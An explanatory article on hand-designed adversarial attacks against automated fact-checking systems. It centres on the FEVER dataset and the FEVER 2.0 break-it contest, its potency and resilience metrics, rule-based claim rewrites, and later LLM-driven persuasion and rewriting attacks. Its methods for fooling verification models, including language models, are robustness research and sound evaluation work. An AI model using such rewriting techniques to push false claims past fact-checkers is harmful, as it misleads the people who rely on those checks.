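# Hand-designed attacks on automated fact-checking systems

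## What is a hand-designed attack on a fact-checking system?

An automated fact-checking system is a program that takes a short statement, called a claim, searches a collection of documents for evidence about it, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. A hand-designed attack is a set of claims meant to make such a system answer wrongly, using a trick devised by people rather than by a model. People may write the claims one by one, or write a template or rewriting rule that a program then applies many times. They usually target a suspected weakness, such as difficulty combining two facts, reasoning about dates or comparing numbers. A system that scores well on ordinary test claims may have learned patterns that work only on claims of that kind, and the attack is meant to reveal this by using claims on which those patterns fail.

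The founding experiments date from 2019 and 2020. Newer language models have since replaced the systems they tested, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test material. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) found in their survey of the field, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, that most studies of attacks on claims use FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset from 2018, or its 2019 successor.

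### One claim, from search to label

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators had checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. One claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA."

A typical system of the period handled such a claim in two steps. The retrieval step found documents and selected sentences from them. The baseline system released with the dataset compared the words and word pairs in the claim with those in each Wikipedia page, weighting rare words more heavily. It kept the five closest pages, then the five closest sentences from those pages. For the riots claim, a perfect search would return two sentences, both of which are needed. One, from the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, gives their other name and places them in Los Angeles County. The other, from the county's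 own page, says it is the most populous county in the country. The inference step (also known as natural language inference) then used the claim and the retrieved sentences to pick a label, in this case SUPPORTED.

FEVER has three labels. SUPPORTED and REFUTED mean that the selected sentences give strong reason to believe the claim true or false, and NOT ENOUGH INFO means that nothing in Wikipedia settles it. The standard for REFUTED is stricter than everyday judgement. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the annotation guidelines label "Shakira is Canadian" NOT ENOUGH INFO, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to fill the gap from their own knowledge. Anyone writing attack claims has to know such conventions, or they may mislabel a claim and count a system's correct answer as an error.

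For every SUPPORTED or REFUTED claim, the annotators also recorded the gold evidence, which is the sentences that support or refute it. A claim can have several sets of gold evidence, each sufficient on its own. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) gives the example "Lily James has been on TV". One set is a single sentence about her part in the series *Just William*. Another is a pair of sentences, one naming her role in *Downton Abbey* and one, from another page, identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television drama.

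Scoring takes both the label and the evidence into account. Write y for the gold label, ŷ for the system's label, E₁ to Eₖ for the gold evidence sets and Ê for the sentences the system returned. The system gets the claim right when

ŷ = y, and either y = NOT ENOUGH INFO or Eᵢ ⊆ Ê for at least one i.

The FEVER score is the share of claims that pass this test, so returning only one sentence of a two-sentence evidence set earns nothing towards it. Label accuracy is the share of claims with ŷ = y, regardless of evidence. A system that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO to every claim gets 33.33% on both measures if the test set has equal numbers of each label.

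A system's label accuracy can be much higher than its FEVER score. In the first FEVER contest, held in 2018, the winning system, UNC, reached a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%, according to Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. The baseline had 48.84% and 27.45%, so it often gave the right label without the sentences to justify it. Its designers examined 961 of its failures by hand and found that the retrieval step had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of them. In 13.84%, the evidence was suitable but the inference step misjudged it. Retrieval was the weaker step, though an attacker could target either. For 21.85% of the sampled claims, the system had found new evidence that the annotators had missed, so a system's FEVER score can be lower than it deserves.

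### Why researchers expected failures

The suspicion began with how people had written the claims. Each annotator saw one sentence, drawn at random from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, and wrote claims containing a single piece of information about the page's subject. To allow harder claims, the designers supplied a "dictionary", the opening sentences of the pages linked from that sentence. Annotators then altered their claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by inserting "not", so the designers added examples and changed the interface to discourage this.

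Claims made this way tend to be simple. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the FEVER development set, which researchers use for tuning, 83.18% of SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims need only one piece of evidence and 89% need only one page. Dates occur in 17.81% of the development claims and times in 0.22%. A system could therefore do badly on dates, or on claims that join two pages, with little effect on its ordinary test score. An earlier system by two members of the group had retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims needing one sentence, 17% of those needing two and 3% of those needing three or more. The group also examined claims on which three of the best 2018 systems disagreed, and found that numbers and dates were the most common kinds of named item in them.

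The training claims also repeated the same phrases. Thorne and Vlachos counted pairs of adjacent words in them and found "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" among the most frequent. They suspected that systems trained on these phrases would make mistakes when the same fact was worded differently. Related work on language inference had already found that models relied on accidental cues in their training data. In FEVER, the UNC system used an explicit shortcut by ranking candidate pages partly by how many people visited them, which helps in a dataset built from popular pages but might not elsewhere.

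Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, describe the problem as one of sampling. Most sentences in an encyclopedia follow a few patterns, so a random sample seldom includes exceptions, such as a passage that reports an allegation and declares it false in the next sentence. A system that accepts any matching sentence will do fine until it meets one of these exceptions. This is only circumstantial evidence of a weakness, because a rare kind of claim may still be easy to check, and the only way to find out is to test systems on such claims.

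### Degrees of hand work

Attacks differ in how much of the work people do, and at one extreme a person writes every claim. For example, Kim and Allan wrote "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents." The label is REFUTED because Wikipedia's page on Harvard lists eight, but the claim doesn't name Harvard, so it gives a search few useful words for finding that page. Writing such claims is slow because the writer must also supply the gold evidence. Kim and Allan submitted 103 hand-written claims, including 30 ordinary ones added to balance the labels.

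Filling in a template produces claims more quickly. For another attack, the team had a program collect regions from Wikipedia, with their areas and the larger regions that contain them, and insert the names into a fixed sentence. One result was "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh." Nerva is in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 square kilometres. Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252, so the claim is REFUTED. The team devised the reasoning and the template, and the program found the names and produced 100 claims.

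A hand-written rule rewrites an existing claim by finding a pattern in it and substituting a replacement. One of Thorne and Vlachos's rules searches for claims of the form `(.+) is a (.+)` and rewrites them as `There exists a $2 called $1`, where `$1` and `$2` stand for the text matched by the first and second brackets. FEVER contains the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is labelled REFUTED because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. The rule turns it into "There exists a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", and the label stays the same. A negating rule turns it into "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", and the label changes to SUPPORTED. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, a later version of the experiment by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, applied 61 such rules to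 9,999 claims and produced 21,348 new ones.

A model can also write the claims while people check them. In *TMLab* (2019), Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, a team at Samsung, adapted the language model GPT-2 to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages. It produced sentences such as "Hoile's true interest is in fact the Swedish progressive metal band, Stockholm", about a Danish artist. Two linguists independently labelled each claim and agreed on 58.5% of them. The team then extracted the evidence by hand.

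In a fully automated attack, nobody writes the claim or the rule. Thorne and colleagues tested one that replaces nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, a lexical database, then translates the sentence into another language and back. Automation increases the number and variety of rewrites, but it also increases the risk that a rewrite is ungrammatical or no longer fits its label. Better language models have not removed that risk. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewrites of FEVER claims by current models and reports that standard measures often count a rewrite as a successful attack when its meaning has been corrupted.

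Researchers use these terms more loosely than this scale does. Hidey and colleagues label their date attack "automatic" because a program produced the claims, while the organisers of FEVER 2.0 say the same attack used hand-written rules. We count it as hand-designed because people wrote those rules to exploit a weakness they had in mind.

All these attacks change the claim and leave the evidence alone. FEVER treats its copy of Wikipedia as fixed, so an attacker cannot plant a misleading sentence in it. A rewritten claim can also keep the original's gold evidence, so the attacker doesn't have to search for new evidence. Other researchers do tamper with the evidence, for example by adding fabricated articles to the collection. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate family of attacks, along with attacks that generate claims and evidence together. Attacks on the evidence test whether a system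 can withstand a poisoned source, while hand-designed claims test only whether it can find and understand the right sentences in a sound one.

### The FEVER 2.0 contest

The main trial of these methods was FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest whose format came from computer security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), small teams write software to a specification that includes security goals, other teams look for defects in it, and the builders then repair what the attackers found. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted this format to language processing, without the repair phase. Attackers took a sentence from a dataset and made a small, targeted change. For example, they might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as favourable but contains "mad", a word that a crude program could read as a complaint. An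 attack succeeded only if the system got one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, which made it easier to trace the failure to the change. FEVER 2.0 did not require such pairs, so the cause of a failure can be harder to isolate.

Earlier researchers also wrote difficult examples by hand. Thorne and colleagues cite such collections for machine translation, sentiment analysis and language understanding. They point out that none of these collections factored the correctness of the examples into the score, since their creators could reasonably trust sentences they had written themselves.

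*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest's build phase, in which teams trained systems on the original FEVER data and submitted them in a form that the organisers could run. The attackers had eight targets: the three new entries that qualified, the four best systems of 2018 (UNC, UCLMR, Athene and Papelo) and the original baseline.

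In the break phase, each attacking team could submit up to 1,000 claims, with equal numbers for the three labels. The claims had to be new, not copied from FEVER. While preparing them, a team could send a sample of 50 claims to a test server twice a day and get back every system's FEVER score on the sample. Breakers could therefore drop ideas that did not work, without seeing inside any system. Kim and Allan used the server to test five claims, including "More than 10 people have walked on the moon." Only one of the seven systems' 35 answers combined the right label with the evidence Kim and Allan had recorded. It was UNC's answer to a claim that Borneo is larger than Crete. This result somewhat overstates the failure, because other sentences in Wikipedia might also have served as evidence for four of the five claims.

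The organisers annotated the submitted claims, checking that each was grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. They used the results in two measures, potency for the attacks and resilience for the systems. Three outside teams qualified as breakers. The Columbia team, whose members later wrote *DeSePtion*, submitted its full allowance of 1,000 claims; the Massachusetts team submitted 203 and the Samsung team 155. The organisers added a set made with their own rewriting rules. Papelo's author also entered as a breaker but submitted only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which broke the rule requiring a balance of labels.

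For the fix phase, the organisers released half of each breaker's claims for teams to study and use in repairing a system, and kept the other half hidden as a test. Only the Columbia team submitted a repaired system.

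## How is the success of an attack measured?

The organisers of FEVER 2.0 scored attacks and systems on the hidden half of each submission, 1,180 claims in all. Potency and resilience take into account the quality of the claims as well as the systems' errors, because a system's failure on a garbled or wrongly labelled claim reveals no weakness in the system.

### Potency

The potency of an attack a is

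Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σ (1 − f(s, a)), summed over every system s in S.

S is the set of systems under attack, and |S| is the number of systems, which was eight in FEVER 2.0. The term f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the claims in attack a, as a fraction, so 1 − f(s, a) is the share of those claims on which the system failed. The raw potency is the average of these shares across the systems. The correctness rate, cₐ, is the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules.

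The eight systems averaged a FEVER score of 20.34% on the Massachusetts team's claims, so the raw potency was 79.66%. The organisers accepted 66 of the 102 claims, a correctness rate of 64.71%. Potency was therefore 0.7966 × 0.6471, or about 51.5%.

The table gives the results for all the breakers. The correctness rates and potencies come from Thorne and colleagues' report on the contest, and the other figures come from the breakers' own papers, except Papelo's raw potency, which is calculated from its other two figures.

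| Breaker | Claims scored | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 79 | 78.80 | 84.81 | 66.83 |
| Columbia | 501 | 68.51 | 81.44 | 55.79 |
| Massachusetts | 102 | 79.66 | 64.71 | 51.54 |
| Organisers' rewriting rules | 498 | 60.34 | 82.33 | 49.68 |
| Papelo (disqualified) | – | 71.20 | 91.00 | 64.79 |

The Massachusetts claims caused the most failures, but the team finished third because the organisers rejected so many of them. Kim and Allan report that 25.7% of their claims had an incorrect label and 22.8% were ungrammatical, with 8.9% counted as both. Those figures would leave 60.4% acceptable, a little below the official rate, and Kim and Allan don't explain the difference. Most of the labelling errors came from claims based on sentences in which Wikipedia calls something "not clear". The team wrote claims asserting the unclear point and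 labelled them NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the annotators rejected 17 of the 20. The Samsung team lost about 15% of its claims, mostly to repeated words and wrong verb forms. The correctness rate counts both kinds of error equally, although a claim with a clumsy verb may still be a fair test, unlike a mislabelled one.

Niewiński and colleagues report a raw potency of 78.80% for their own attack, the Samsung team's, while Hidey and colleagues report 79.97% for the same attack. Multiplying by the correctness rate turns the first figure into 66.83%, which is the official potency, and the second into 67.82%. Only the first figure is arithmetically possible. Testing 79 claims on eight systems produces 632 answers, and 498 failures make 78.80%, but no whole number of failures makes 79.97%. The difference changes which team had the highest raw potency, and with the correct figure it was Massachusetts,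 by less than a percentage point.

In their papers, Kim and Allan, like the Columbia team, call the raw figure "potency" and the final one "adjusted potency".

### Why the labels had to balance

The organisers disqualified Papelo's entry because it contained only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. Its potency of 64.79% would otherwise have placed it second, and it had the highest correctness rate of any entry.

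Without the rule requiring balanced labels, a program's score could depend entirely on how often it gives one particular answer. A program that always answered NOT ENOUGH INFO would score 100% on Papelo's set without consulting Wikipedia, and a program that never gave that answer would score zero, however well it read. Potency on such a set largely measures how rarely the systems give that answer. On a balanced set, a program that always gives the same answer can score no more than a third. An attacker who writes only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims also avoids the slow work of finding gold evidence, which the other breakers had to do for about two thirds of their claims.

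### Resilience

The resilience of a system s is

Resilience(s) = Σ cₐ f(s, a) / Σ cₐ, with both sums taken over every attack a.

This is the system's average FEVER score across the attacks, weighted toward attacks with higher correctness rates. The organisers included their own rewritten claims in the calculation but left out Papelo's. The new systems included DOMLIN, which used the language model BERT both to select sentences and to judge them, and GPLSI, which broke claims and evidence into subject–relation–object triples and compared their meanings.

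| System | Ordinary FEVER score (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| UCLMR | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| Columbia | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

Every system did much worse on the attacks than on ordinary claims. UNC, the 2018 winner, lost more than half its score. The ranking also changed. Papelo, seventh of the eight on ordinary claims, came first on the attacks, and DOMLIN fell from first to third by a hundredth of a point.

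Such narrow gaps are not very reliable, partly because the formula weights each attack by its correctness rate but not by its size. The Samsung team's 79 claims therefore had slightly more influence on the result than the Columbia team's 501, and a single Samsung claim counted about 6.6 times as much as a single Columbia claim. Thorne and Vlachos had first proposed pooling all the accepted claims and computing one FEVER score over them, which would have given every valid claim the same weight. However, a team that submitted many similar claims could then dominate the result.

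The two kinds of score are also easy to confuse. Hidey and colleagues print the resilience figures in a table headed "FEVER score". Kim and Allan say the repaired Columbia system rose from 32.92% to 68.80%, but the first number is its resilience before the repair and the second is its ordinary FEVER score afterwards. Its resilience rose by 3.69 points.

### What mislabelled claims do to the score

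When a claim is mislabelled, a system's correct judgement counts as an error, so mislabelled claims tend to raise the raw potency. Multiplying by the correctness rate is meant to offset this, but does so only partly.

Mislabelled claims can inflate an attack's potency, as an invented example of 100 claims shows. The systems score 0.5 on the 60 valid claims, which makes 30 failures, and 0.1 on the 40 mislabelled claims, which makes 36 failures. Multiplying the raw potency of 0.66 by the correctness rate of 0.6 gives a potency of 0.396. Only 30 of the 100 claims were both valid and successful, which would give 0.3. The extra 0.096 comes from mislabelled claims that should not have counted.

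The size of the distortion follows from the formula. Let c be the correctness rate, v the share of failures on valid claims and w the share of failures on invalid ones. Raw potency is cv + (1 − c)w, and multiplying it by c gives the potency. The quantity wanted is cv, the share of all submitted claims that were valid and fooled the systems. Potency differs from it by

c(1 − c)(w − v).

The error is zero if every claim is valid, or if the systems fail equally often on valid and invalid claims. It is positive when the invalid claims cause more failures, as mislabelled claims usually will. If the invalid claims are easier, for example because they contain a small grammatical slip but have an obvious answer, potency understates the attack. For a given gap between w and v, the error is greatest when half the claims are invalid.

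The original proposal by Thorne and Vlachos did not have this defect. They counted failures only on accepted claims, then multiplied by the share of claims accepted. In the invented case, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Thorne and colleagues changed the formula in the later version of the experiment. They scored 1,000 claims from each attack but checked only about 100 by hand, because checking all of them would have cost too much. A sample can estimate the correctness rate, but it does not identify which unchecked claims are bad. With 100 claims, an estimated rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

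The FEVER 2.0 organisers had checked every claim and could have excluded the invalid ones, but the published scores show that they kept them in. The Samsung team's raw potency of 78.80% corresponds to a whole number of failures if all 79 claims are counted, but not if only the 67 valid ones are.

The organisers published separate average scores for valid claims, grouped by type of attack, but omitted types with five claims or fewer. These averages allow an estimate of how much the inclusion of invalid claims affected the official results. For the Samsung team, they cover 53 of the 67 valid claims and imply that an average system failed on about 36 of them. It could have failed on any number of the other 14. Between 45.9% and 63.6% of the team's claims were therefore valid and fooled an average system, so the official potency of 66.83% is too high even at the top of that range. The same calculation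 gives 41.4% to 51.2% for the Massachusetts team, also below its official 51.54%, and 53.8% to 57.6% for the Columbia team, a range that includes its official 55.79%. The Samsung team may still have had the strongest attack, but by this stricter count its lead over Columbia is at most just under ten percentage points, compared with 11 officially, and Columbia may even have been ahead.

### Credit for not deciding

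Papelo may have ranked first in resilience partly because the rules require no evidence for a NOT ENOUGH INFO answer. A system that cannot find good evidence can choose this label and be right about a third of the time on a balanced set, whereas a guess of SUPPORTED or REFUTED will usually score zero.

In FEVER 2.0, a program that answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to every claim would have had a resilience of about 33%. This would have put it level with the Columbia system, in fourth place, and ahead of the 2018 winner.

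Thorne and Vlachos had seen Papelo behave this way before the contest. When they rewrote claims of all three labels without changing their meaning, Papelo had the highest FEVER score of the four leading 2018 systems, at 57.21%, and its most common answer was NOT ENOUGH INFO. They also tested more elaborate rewrites that negated the claim, using only SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so NOT ENOUGH INFO was never the correct answer. Papelo then had the lowest score of the four, at 28.81%. The negation itself may have caused some of its errors, but this reversal would be expected if much of its apparent strength came from answering NOT ENOUGH INFO.

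The evidence from the contest itself is less direct, because the organisers did not publish Papelo's answers label by label. They did find that the systems differed widely in how readily they answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. On 18 valid claims with that label, which the Massachusetts team wrote only to balance the labels, the systems' average score was 76.39%, with a spread of 34.33 points.

Falling back on NOT ENOUGH INFO is not always a fault, because someone who consults a fact-checker is probably better served by an admission of ignorance than by a confident error. The FEVER score doesn't reflect this preference, since it counts NOT ENOUGH INFO and REFUTED as equally wrong for a true claim. Resilience therefore doesn't show whether a system understood more of the attacks or was more cautious about them.

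### Right label, missing evidence

A system that gives correct verdicts can still get a FEVER score of zero if it never returns the required sentences. Two attacks in FEVER 2.0 reduced all eight systems to zero in different ways. On nine valid claims that the Samsung team had paraphrased, the systems gave the right label in 31 of 72 answers (43.06%) but never returned a full set of gold evidence. On 38 template claims from the Massachusetts team, they gave the right label in only 16.12% of answers, about half the rate expected from random guessing.

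Thorne and colleagues define f in the potency formula as any measure between 0 and 1, so label accuracy could replace the FEVER score. The raw potency of the Samsung paraphrases would then drop from 100% to 56.94%, while that of the template claims would drop only to 83.88%. Neither measure is entirely correct. A right label without evidence may be a lucky guess, and a journalist could not rely on it. But the breakers may also have missed sentences that would have served equally well as evidence. The organisers published both figures for each type of attack, which at least indicates whether an attack led to false verdicts or only to missing evidence.

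### Failures the attack did not cause

Potency also includes errors that the systems would have made anyway. Thorne and colleagues calculated a potency of 43.46% for a sample of unaltered FEVER claims. The six systems they tested included two weak baselines, and even the best systems failed on about a third of ordinary claims. A potency of 50% therefore does not mean that an attack made the systems fail on half of the claims they would otherwise have handled correctly.

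Potency also depends on which systems are attacked. Adding a weak system to the pool raises the potency of every attack even if the claims stay the same, so scores from experiments with different systems are not directly comparable. For example, the 49.68% for the organisers' rules in FEVER 2.0 cannot be compared directly with the 43.46% for unaltered claims, because they come from different sets of systems.

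For a rewritten claim, evaluators can test the system on both the original and the rewrite and count only the cases where the answer got worse. A claim written from scratch has no original to compare against, which is one reason a contest that accepted both kinds needed an absolute measure such as potency.

### Attack success rate

Recent studies mostly attack existing claims by rewriting them, and they tend to report an attack success rate instead of potency. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used a language model to restate claims with techniques of persuasion such as slogans, repetition and vague wording. They define the rate as

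attack success rate = claims judged correctly before the attack but wrongly after it / claims judged correctly before the attack.

The attack success rate leaves out errors that the system was already making. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 claims right, and rewriting the claims turns 20 of those 80 into errors while the 20 it already got wrong stay wrong. The attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%. For the same result, the drop in accuracy is 20 percentage points, and raw potency, calculated from labels alone, is 40%.

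Leite and colleagues also report separately the two directions of error that potency combines. In one test, they gave a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa the gold evidence for FEVER claims and rewrote the claims with randomly chosen techniques. The classifier accepted only 7.0% of false claims as true but rejected 39.2% of true claims. An attacker trying to get false claims accepted would have had little success, even though the attack did considerable damage overall. The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. When the researchers tried all 15 techniques on each claim and kept the most harmful version, the two rates rose to 75.9% and 100%.

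Their design avoids some of the problems with the 2019 measures. They score retrieval separately, by the share of the relevant Wikipedia pages that a search returns, so that retrieval failures are not mistaken for failures to understand the evidence. They also had annotators check labels before the attack, judging 690 rewritten claims against the gold evidence without seeing the originals. The team discarded eight of its 23 techniques because they preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among the remaining techniques, fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites turned a true claim false or a false claim true.

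In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) check validity claim by claim. They attack fact-checkers that use a language model to search the open web. The attack is automated, with one model repeatedly rewriting a claim while others assess the result. A rewrite counts as a success only if the fact-checker's verdict is wrong, the rewrite stays close in meaning to the original without contradicting it, and the fact-checker's explanation still concerns the claim. People review borderline cases.

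In one of their experiments, the validity test reversed which version of the attack looked better. The full version, which includes a component that monitors the meaning of each rewrite during the attack, produced wrong verdicts for 42.1% of claims and valid successes for 36.6%. Without the monitoring, wrong verdicts rose slightly to 43.3%, but valid successes fell to 23.1%, because nearly half of the apparent successes came from rewrites that no longer meant the same thing.

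Both studies drop claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO and have systems judge only whether a claim is true or false, so a system can no longer gain by falling back on that label. Refusals to answer cause a similar problem. HiSS, one of the three systems Ou and colleagues targeted, refused so often on claims spelled with look-alike symbols that they left the result out of their comparison.

No common standard has replaced potency. Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that the field lacks agreed models, measures and limits on how far an attacker may alter a claim. Even "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. One definition in the survey counts only cases where the attack produced the false verdict the attacker wanted, while a separate "system fail rate" covers wrong verdicts of any kind. Two studies may report the same success rate for attacks of quite different strength, depending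 on which claims they include in the denominator and how strictly they test for validity.

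## What can simple rewriting rules reveal?

A rewritten claim can be checked against the same evidence as the original, so if a system judges the original correctly but the rewrite incorrectly, the wording is probably the cause. Even crude rules can therefore help researchers find out what a system has learned from its training data and which of its two steps fails.

### The 61 rules

Thorne and colleagues designed their rules to exploit the habits of FEVER's annotators. They took the most frequent word pairs in the training claims and identified the sentence patterns around them, including "X is a Y", "X was directed by Y" and "X died on Y". They then wrote rules to reword these patterns in ways the training claims seldom do. They did not use any particular system's answers to write the rules, which Liu and colleagues' survey lists as a "Dataset Bias" attack.

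Of the 61 rules, 19 keep the claim's meaning, for instance by switching between active and passive. Another 19 make a simple negation, and the other 23 make a complex negation, which both rewords and negates the claim. The negating rules swap the labels SUPPORTED and REFUTED. The patterns and templates below come from the paper, in simplified notation. The example claims use facts about the film *Bullitt* and its star.

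| Kind of rule | Pattern | Template | Original claim (SUPPORTED) | Rewritten claim | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | X was directed by Y | Y is the director of X | Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates | Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt | SUPPORTED |
| Simple negation | X was an Y | X was not an Y | Steve McQueen was an actor | Steve McQueen was not an actor | REFUTED |
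| Complex negation | X was directed by Y | There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y | Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates | There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Peter Yates | REFUTED |

Some of the templates can produce wrong labels. One rule replaces "X was born in Y" with "X was never born". If the original claim is true, the rewrite is false and the label should change. But if the original is false because it names the wrong town, the rewrite is also false and the label should stay the same. The complex negation in the table could be mislabeled for a different reason, since a second film called *Bullitt* by another director would make it true.

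Most of the faulty claims arose because a rule matched a sentence that its designers had not foreseen. For example, the FEVER claim "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" fits the pattern "X is a Y", so the rule produced "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer."

Thorne and colleagues judged 89.5% of a sample of about 100 rewrites to be correct. In the first version of the experiment, Thorne and Vlachos had inspected 300 rewrites and found 30 faulty ones. Of those, 21 referred to a person as "it", eight came from sentences too complex for the rule, and one kept a grammatical error from the original. Because a bad rule repeats its mistakes, its author can find them in a small sample and correct the template. Current language models make more varied mistakes. In the experiments for *AtomEval*, annotators checked 420 rewrites by such models and rejected 217, for faults that included distorting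 the central fact, contradicting themselves or drifting to another topic.

The rules also cover just a few very common kinds of sentence, so the results are limited to how systems handle those. In the first version, only 2,708 of 9,999 claims matched any of the patterns, and the program made 29,495 rewrites from these, nearly eleven for each matching claim.

### Damage to each step

Thorne and colleagues compared each system's results on the original and rewritten claims. For retrieval, they measured recall, the share of the gold evidence that the system returned. They also gave gold evidence to two inference models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, to see how well they would do if retrieval were perfect.

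| System | Evidence recall (%), original → rewritten | Label accuracy (%), original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 71.47 → 50.00 | 75.58 → 57.26 |
| UNC | 78.07 → 71.62 | 70.27 → 50.35 |
| UCLMR | 80.78 → 75.98 | 74.67 → 51.35 |
| Athene | 86.04 → 80.93 | 67.56 → 36.84 |
| Baseline search + Decomposable Attention | 45.50 → 39.20 | 46.49 → 37.44 |
| Baseline search + ESIM | 45.50 → 39.20 | 49.75 → 37.34 |
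| Gold evidence + Decomposable Attention | – | 82.38 → 62.56 |
| Gold evidence + ESIM | – | 83.58 → 60.66 |

Most systems lost only about five or six points of recall. They searched largely by keyword, and the rules mostly reorder a claim's words and add common ones such as "there", changes that a keyword search ignores. Papelo lost 21 points. It also found documents by keyword, but it chose sentences from them with an inference model, so the unfamiliar wording disrupted its search as well. But its precision, the share of returned sentences that belonged to the gold evidence, rose from 95% to 98%.

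Label accuracy fell much more. The four best systems lost between 18 and 31 points, and the two inference models lost 20 and 23 points even when given the gold evidence, so poor retrieval cannot explain their losses. Faulty rewrites cannot explain most of the damage either. They made up about a tenth of the claims, so even if each had turned a right answer into a wrong one, they would account for only about ten points.

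Athene lost the most accuracy, although it still found 81% of the evidence. It answered SUPPORTED to most of the rewritten claims, and its accuracy was 36.84%. A program that always answered SUPPORTED would get a third of them right, so Athene's inference step was barely distinguishing between claims.

Thorne and Vlachos break down the results by kind of rule for the first version of the experiment, which used 65 rules and a different part of the dataset. With gold evidence, Decomposable Attention lost 12 points on rewrites that kept the meaning, 32 on simple negations and 40 on complex ones. UNC, UCLMR and Papelo also lost most on complex negations, but Athene again differed, losing most on rewrites that kept the meaning. Negation was therefore a particular difficulty, but rewording alone also lowered the four best systems' scores by between 15 and 28 points.

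Thorne and Vlachos suspect that the models relied on word overlap. "Bullitt was not directed by Peter Yates" shares nearly all its words with a sentence saying that Yates directed the film, so a model that measures agreement by shared words will tend to accept it. But models could also fail on negated claims if they had learned that claims containing "not" are usually false. Such a model would correctly reject "Bullitt was not directed by Peter Yates" but would also reject "Bullitt was not directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is true. The published scores combine results for true and false claims, so it's impossible to tell from them which shortcut was responsible.

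### Guessing the label from the claim

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found direct evidence of the second shortcut. They trained the language model BERT to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With evidence, UNC's inference model scored only eight points higher than BERT, at 69.7%, and Decomposable Attention scored lower, at 52.1%.

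One possible explanation is that BERT had already learned the facts, because its earlier training included Wikipedia. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler model, InferSent. The version that started with word representations learned from other text, which carry some knowledge of the world, reached 57.3% accuracy, and the version that started with random representations reached 54.1%. Most of the ability to guess labels must therefore have come from the FEVER claims themselves.

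To find the cues, they ranked pairs of words by a measure called local mutual information. For a phrase w and a label l,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)).

Here p(w, l) is the frequency with which the phrase and the label occur together, p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. The first factor is larger for common phrases, and the second for phrases tied to one label. A phrase that occurs once, in a false claim, is perfectly associated with REFUTED but gets a low score, because it would help a model only once.

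The highest-ranked phrase for REFUTED was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences were in REFUTED claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims have that label. For "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to", the figures were 87% to 90%. The same associations held in the development set, at 90% for "did not", so a model that had learned them would score better in testing. Annotators evidently often wrote false claims by denying something true, despite the designers' efforts to discourage it.

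Cues for the other labels were less reliable. Claims containing "at least" were labeled SUPPORTED 72% of the time in the training set but only 48% in the development set. The best cue for NOT ENOUGH INFO was "worked with", but only 40% of the training claims containing it had that label.

### The symmetric test set

A model that uses such cues might also use the evidence, and an ordinary FEVER score can't show how much it depends on each. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test set by hand in which the claim alone gives no information about the label. For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reverse the facts. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs for each original, or 956 in all.

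| Claim | Original evidence: a Spanish-language network | Invented evidence: an English-language network |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Telemundo is an English-language network | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |
| New: Telemundo is a Spanish-language network | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

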